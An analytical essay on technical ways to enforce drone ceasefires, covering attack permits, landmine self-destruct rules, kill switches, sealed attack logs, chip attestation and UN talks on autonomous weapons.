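A drone that is out of contact can't receive a ceasefire order, even a signed one. One solution is to require every drone to have a valid permit before it can attack. The crew would load the permit at launch, and it would expire when the battery was due to run out. To begin a truce, headquarters would stop issuing permits for the zone and wait for the last ones to expire. The order would have to reach only the launch crews, not the drones already in flight. But a crew cut off from headquarters would soon run out of permits. Commanders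 would want to give each crew several days' supply, so a truce might take several days to start.

Before each attack, the lock compares the position, time and weapon type with the ceasefire terms. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed a much more ambitious check, an "ethical governor" that tests every proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue that software is likely to make mistakes when it has to work out everything that is permissible, including whether harm to civilians would be excessive. They propose a weapon with a short list of things it must not attack, such as a Red Cross symbol, a hospital at a known location or a soldier who is surrendering. A person chooses the target, and the weapon aborts the attack if it unexpectedly detects something on the list.

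A ceasefire lock would be closer to this second design, with the truce zone added to the list. Because it could only block attacks, its mistakes would be easier to tolerate during a truce than those of a system that picks targets.

The terms also need an exception for self-defence, which is the easiest part to abuse. If a crew can lift the lock by reporting that it is under attack, some crews will report attacks that never happened. It would be safer to exempt particular weapons, such as interceptors that can only hit incoming missiles and drones. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) suggest a similar exemption from a ban on autonomous weapons. A person would supervise the exempt systems, which would wait for a human decision whenever there was time for one. Any response beyond interception could require the pause and human approval described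 earlier.

The lock should log what it blocks and allows. Both sides also need to know how the restriction ends. It could expire on a fixed date, or either side could cancel it after giving notice.

Geofences, signed messages and data recorders are in ordinary commercial use, and armies already have some weapons with technical limits on what they can fire or how long they work. Permits that last for one flight, a self-defence exception written for a truce and a log that an enemy could check are still only ideas. Nobody seems to have combined these parts into one system or tested them between two armies trying to get around them.

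### Time limits in landmines

Landmines already use a form of lock that needs no message. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, requires two mechanisms in anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery. One destroys the mine after a set time, and the other is a backup that permanently disables it when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out.

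The first mechanism must destroy at least 90% of the mines within 30 days, and the two mechanisms together must leave no more than one in 1,000 working after 120 days. If an army scatters 8,000 mines, up to 800 may still be live after a month, and up to eight after four months.

The protocol includes exceptions to make it acceptable to armies. They may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these mechanisms if they fence, mark and guard the area and clear it before they leave. For scattered mines that target vehicles, the mechanisms are required only "to the extent feasible". The protocol doesn't cover anti-ship mines.

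A drone can wait on the ground long after its battery would have run out in flight. Crews in Ukraine land some drones beside roads and leave them there until a vehicle passes, much like mines. A timer that shut them down after 120 days would be useless for a weekend truce. Negotiators would need these drones to shut down within hours, and they would have to set that limit before the war or early in it, because nobody can easily collect thousands of drones from behind enemy lines to change their timers.

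The protocol's rules on information are also of limited help in ceasefires. After active hostilities end, each side must tell the other about mines it laid in areas it no longer controls. But while either side's troops are still on the other's territory, as they are after many ceasefires, both sides may keep this information secret for security reasons.

### Who holds the switch

The simplest arrangement leaves the switch with the weapon's owner. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy decided in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) to buy such devices for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those held by US forces. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, officials wanted to prevent "an Ally Seizing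 a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". Patell and Guest note that these locks restrict individuals but not the military as a whole.

A government could put a similar lock on its own crews' drones. In Ukraine's recent truces, thousands of crews could each decide whether to fire. A lock would let a leader stop them all from firing at once. The enemy could see whether the attacks had stopped, so it wouldn't need to inspect the software. If the government had announced the lock, it also couldn't blame hundreds of strikes on undisciplined crews.

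Governments should find an owner-held lock easy to accept because they can remove it whenever they like. For the same reason, it gives the enemy no protection against a government that plans to break the truce. Officers may also weaken a lock that could hinder them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Air Force kept an unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

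A supplier can impose a limit that the user doesn't want, because the user needs the weapon. American officials told the Wall Street Journal in December 2022 that the United States had secretly altered the HIMARS rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles, to reduce the risk of a wider war with Russia. Within a year, the United States was sending Ukraine long-range missiles for these launchers, so the limit lasted only as long as the supplier wanted it.

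A communications company can restrict a whole army in minutes. Ukrainian forces rely heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In September 2022 Musk refused a request to provide coverage near Crimea for an attack by naval drones. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive that same month, but SpaceX disputed the report. In February 2026 SpaceX worked with Ukraine to limit service in the area to registered terminals, which shut out those that Russian troops were using without permission.

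Similar doubts have arisen about Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments. In 2024 the chair of a US congressional committee asked whether the company was withholding it from American forces in Taiwan. SpaceX replied that it was meeting all its government contracts.

In principle, a satellite network could enforce a ceasefire by cutting off drones in the agreed zone. The cutoff would not stop drones that use ordinary radio, fibre-optic cable or onboard autonomy. It would also give the company that runs the network great influence over the war. Cutting off only one side would shift the balance of power and might encourage the other to attack. A network can also fail by accident. In July 2025, a worldwide Starlink outage of about two and a half hours cut service along the entire Ukrainian front.

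DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, could in theory have restricted both armies in Ukraine, because both have flown its products. For years its software stopped drones from flying in certain areas, such as around airports. In January 2025 the company replaced these barriers in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. It said that responsibility belonged with the operator, and US regulators had never required the barriers. Some sellers had long offered modifications that removed them. DJI's decision suggests that a supplier will not enforce a limit for long if its customers dislike it and no government requires it.

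The law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed kill switches for military weapons in *Scientific American* in 2014, after the Islamic State captured American-made equipment from the Iraqi army. The case for a switch is strongest when the weapon has been stolen, because the rightful owner and the supplier both want it to stop working. In a ceasefire, the army holding the weapon is the rightful owner, and it may fear that the supplier, or an enemy who has stolen the codes, will turn the weapon off when the army most needs it.

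The two enemies could instead give the switch to a neutral government or an international body. Both would have to trust it to resist pressure from the other side's allies. One successful cyberattack could also disarm an army or release every weapon at once. If the restriction expired each week unless the neutral party renewed it, an army would face less risk, because a failure would leave it able to defend itself. But the truce might then end at each weekly deadline, and either side could prepare an attack for that date.

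Patell and Guest describe a comparable default in the UN resolution behind the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Once a participant complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. This prevented a deadlock in the Council from protecting a violator, but a false or exaggerated complaint could also have restored sanctions.

Allies have sometimes put weapons under joint control, so that neither side could fire them without the other. British and American officers each held a key to the Thor nuclear missiles stationed in Britain from the late 1950s. Enemies have much less reason to accept such a veto, because a side attacked with other weapons would need its attacker's permission to fire back with the jointly controlled ones.

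Nepal's 2006 peace agreement used a more acceptable arrangement. The Maoist rebels put about 3,500 weapons in storage containers, and the army stored the same number of its own. Each side kept the key to its containers, but the UN monitored the containers with sirens and recording equipment. Either side could have taken back its weapons, though not secretly. Fighting between them did not resume, surely more because of politics than because of the monitoring.

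An alarm of this kind would be useful even if it often failed. In the earlier example, A could expect 60 from a surprise attack and B could expect 45, so no division of a province worth 100 could satisfy both. If the other side has warning, these figures fall to 45 and 30. Suppose A and B split the province 60–40, and removing the locks sets off an alarm in time in one case out of three. B can then expect 40 from attacking (a third of 30 plus two-thirds of 45), the same as its share. A can expect 55, less than its share of 60. If the alarm works more often than that, both sides can expect less from a surprise attack than from keeping the split.

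### What a leaky lock would let through

Preventing every violation is much harder than removing the advantage of surprise. During the truces of spring 2026, the armies in Ukraine accused each other of thousands of drone strikes a day. If 8,000 attacks were attempted each day, a lock that blocked 99.9% of them would still let through eight a day, or 240 a month.

This assumes that crews try to attack as often as they did without a truce. If 95% of the attempts stop because crews obey their orders, only 400 remain, and the lock lets through an average of two every five days. So a lock works best as a supplement to clear orders, because without them thousands of people would be trying to get around it.

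As with stop orders, many weapons may fail at once. A wrong clock setting could unlock every drone on the same morning, or leave them all locked after the truce had ended. An army can reduce the second danger by choosing a lock that opens when it breaks, but then anyone who wants to attack has a reason to break it. Nuclear locks are designed to stay shut when they break, because an unauthorised nuclear explosion is far worse than a missile that fails to launch. Few commanders would choose that design for a cheap drone that protects their trenches.

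Patell and Guest argue that built-in limits reassure an enemy only if they cover a large enough share of the arsenal. FPV drones, which carried out most of the violations that Ukraine counted at Easter 2026, are the hardest to cover. Volunteers and small workshops assemble many of them from commercial parts, so no single supplier could fit a lock to them all. Long-range drones and missiles come from fewer factories and would be easier to lock, but they seem to need locks least, because both armies largely stopped using them in the recent truces without any.

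### Why enemies can't easily check each other's software

An inspector can count the guns in a container but has much less to look at when checking software. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) points out that autonomy may be just a setting on a remotely operated weapon. A ceasefire lock may also be just a setting, which a crew might be able to turn off in a menu. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) observes that even if an army let inspectors read its code, it could upload a different version soon after they left.

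Armies also have good reason not to show their code, since an enemy could use it to deceive their drones. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the same problem is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they help the other side win a war.

A simplified version of their model can be applied to a truce. Suppose B is 10 points better off under the truce than in a renewed war. It could secretly prepare a fleet of unlocked drones, which would use up 1 point and have a 50% chance of being ready before the truce ended. If the drones were ready, B would be 16 points better off than in a renewed war without them. If they were not, B would keep its 10 points unless A discovered the plan and went back to war. With no inspections, B can expect 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 12 points from cheating,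 compared with 10 from keeping the truce, so it cheats. Inspections remove the advantage of cheating only if they would uncover an unfinished plan at least 40% of the time.

But suppose that every 10 percentage points of detection also weaken B by 1 point in a future war, because A's inspectors learn where B keeps its drones and how they work. If A would attack once B had lost more than 3 points, B can safely allow no more than 30% detection. A needs 40%, so they can't agree, even though both would prefer the truce. Better inspectors would not help if they also learned more secrets, so the two sides need a method that reveals cheating without revealing much else.

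Coe and Vaynman found this conflict between inspection and security in several arms races. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspections of presidential palaces and of the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 war.

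Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were.

The most practical terms for a drone ceasefire may therefore be rules about visible behaviour, like those proposed for preventing incidents. B would use the lock to keep its promise, and A could watch from its own side of the line to see whether B's drones followed the rules.

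States sometimes reach arms control agreements without inspections. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, though it considers these the most fragile. Gubrud and Altmann note that states have largely respected bans on some weapons, such as blinding lasers, without formal checks. A truce is harder to keep than a ban on a weapon of little military value, however, because breaking it with a successful surprise attack could win territory.

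Politics can also change what enemies are willing to show each other. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that a new leader or social unrest can make an arms control agreement possible by making a rival's intentions less certain. Rivals that already had an informal understanding tend to agree to light monitoring as a hedge, while those that expect deception may take a risk on an agreement with intensive inspections. Most enemies negotiating a ceasefire probably expect deception.

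### Sealed logs

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to check an attack afterwards without inspecting the weapon's code. They designed it to show that a person had ordered each attack, as a ban on autonomous weapons would require. The army would make and keep its own recording of what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.

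A computer would then calculate a hash of the recording, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit. A sealed device would store the hash with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, it would have a public design. A similar device on the weapon would record the moment it fired and receive the hash from the operator's console. If the command came before the shot and the weapon has the hash, the console and the weapon were in contact and a person could have ordered the attack.

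International inspectors would collect the hashes regularly but could learn nothing about the attacks from them. They might later become suspicious of an attack if weapons reacted faster than any person could, or if a swarm split into more groups than the army had operators to control. They would then ask for the recording and calculate its hash again. A match would show that nobody had changed the recording since the attack.

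For a ceasefire, the record could also include the weapon's position and the truce terms loaded at the time. These details would help determine whether a strike inside the zone came from a faulty lock, an invalid permit or an order to attack. Releasing the record would still expose some secrets, but only about one attack, and the army would choose when to do so.

Altmann expects inspectors to wait months before asking for recordings, so that the information no longer helps an enemy, but a government deciding whether to retaliate needs an answer within hours. Perhaps the army could give a neutral expert a short extract at once and the full recording later, but a party with something to hide could refuse or claim that the equipment had failed.

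A small attack drone usually destroys itself and any device it carries. Altmann suggests such weapons send their information to the control station just before they strike, but a drone that has lost its link cannot do this. Unregistered drones would leave no log at all. If ten drones hit a town and an army produced valid records for seven, it could say the other three belonged to someone else.

Kallenborn recommends examining wreckage, which might help in such a case. Investigators could look for the lock's hardware, a radio receiver or a chip designed for AI, and might recover flight records. Russia and Ukraine lose so many drones that investigators would have plenty to examine. But military drones may encrypt their data or be built to destroy their own electronics, and investigators could not tell from a missing lock who had removed it.

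Altmann acknowledges that researchers still have to develop and test the sealed devices and study ways of cheating them. He thinks a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than technology or cost, since armies already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. That seems right for large drones with a permanent link to a base, but less so for a workshop-built drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

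### Chips that vouch for their software

Remote attestation, a newer method, lets one computer prove to another which software it is running. When the machine starts, a protected part of its chip calculates a hash of the software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. An outsider can compare the signed hash with the hash of an approved version. Cloud-computing companies already use this to show customers what is running on their servers.

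In a ceasefire, the two armies could jointly write a small lock program and inspect every line, while each kept its targeting software secret. Each drone would prove before launch that it was running the agreed lock. This would answer much of Altmann's objection about later changes, because a modified lock would have a different hash. The arrangement resembles the programs described earlier that cooperate only after reading each other's code, except that each side would read only the part that limits attacks.

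Attestation still can't show that the lock controls the weapon. A technician might leave the approved chip in place and connect the explosive to something else, or feed the chip a false position. Researchers have broken the protections on some chips they had physical access to, and an army has unlimited access to its own drones. Both sides would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Patell and Guest discuss more ambitious hardware that would prevent AI chips from doing certain things, and cite an estimate that it may take "several years" to develop. A geofence is much simpler to build. But a chip in one drone can't prove that an army has no other drones without chips. Attestation would be most useful for expensive weapons that are few enough that both sides could register and count them.

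### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A general treaty could require some of these features before a war starts, so that enemies wouldn't have to invent them during one. In November 2026, states that belong to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, which includes the mine protocol, met in Geneva. After five days of talks, the conference chair said that the 128 participating states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

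The instrument may not be binding. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, says that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. One diplomat who supported new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

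The major military powers had shown little interest beforehand. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites a separate summit on military AI in Spain, where only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the final agreement and the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not. Blanchard reports that some policymakers would still value a nonbinding text, because it could influence how armies behave and prepare the way for later law.

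In 2023 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target such a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Later versions of the group's working draft have also mentioned self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms. These measures are meant to keep attacks within the laws of war. The wording doesn't require a weapon to stop when a truce begins or set a maximum number of hours it can operate.

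A specific limit on how long autonomous weapons can operate would help a ceasefire even if the agreement never mentioned one. If every such weapon had to shut down within six hours of launch, and each side knew this, an attack two hours into a truce could have come from a weapon launched earlier that nobody was able to recall. An autonomous attack on the second day would mean that the timer had failed or that someone had launched the weapon after the truce began.
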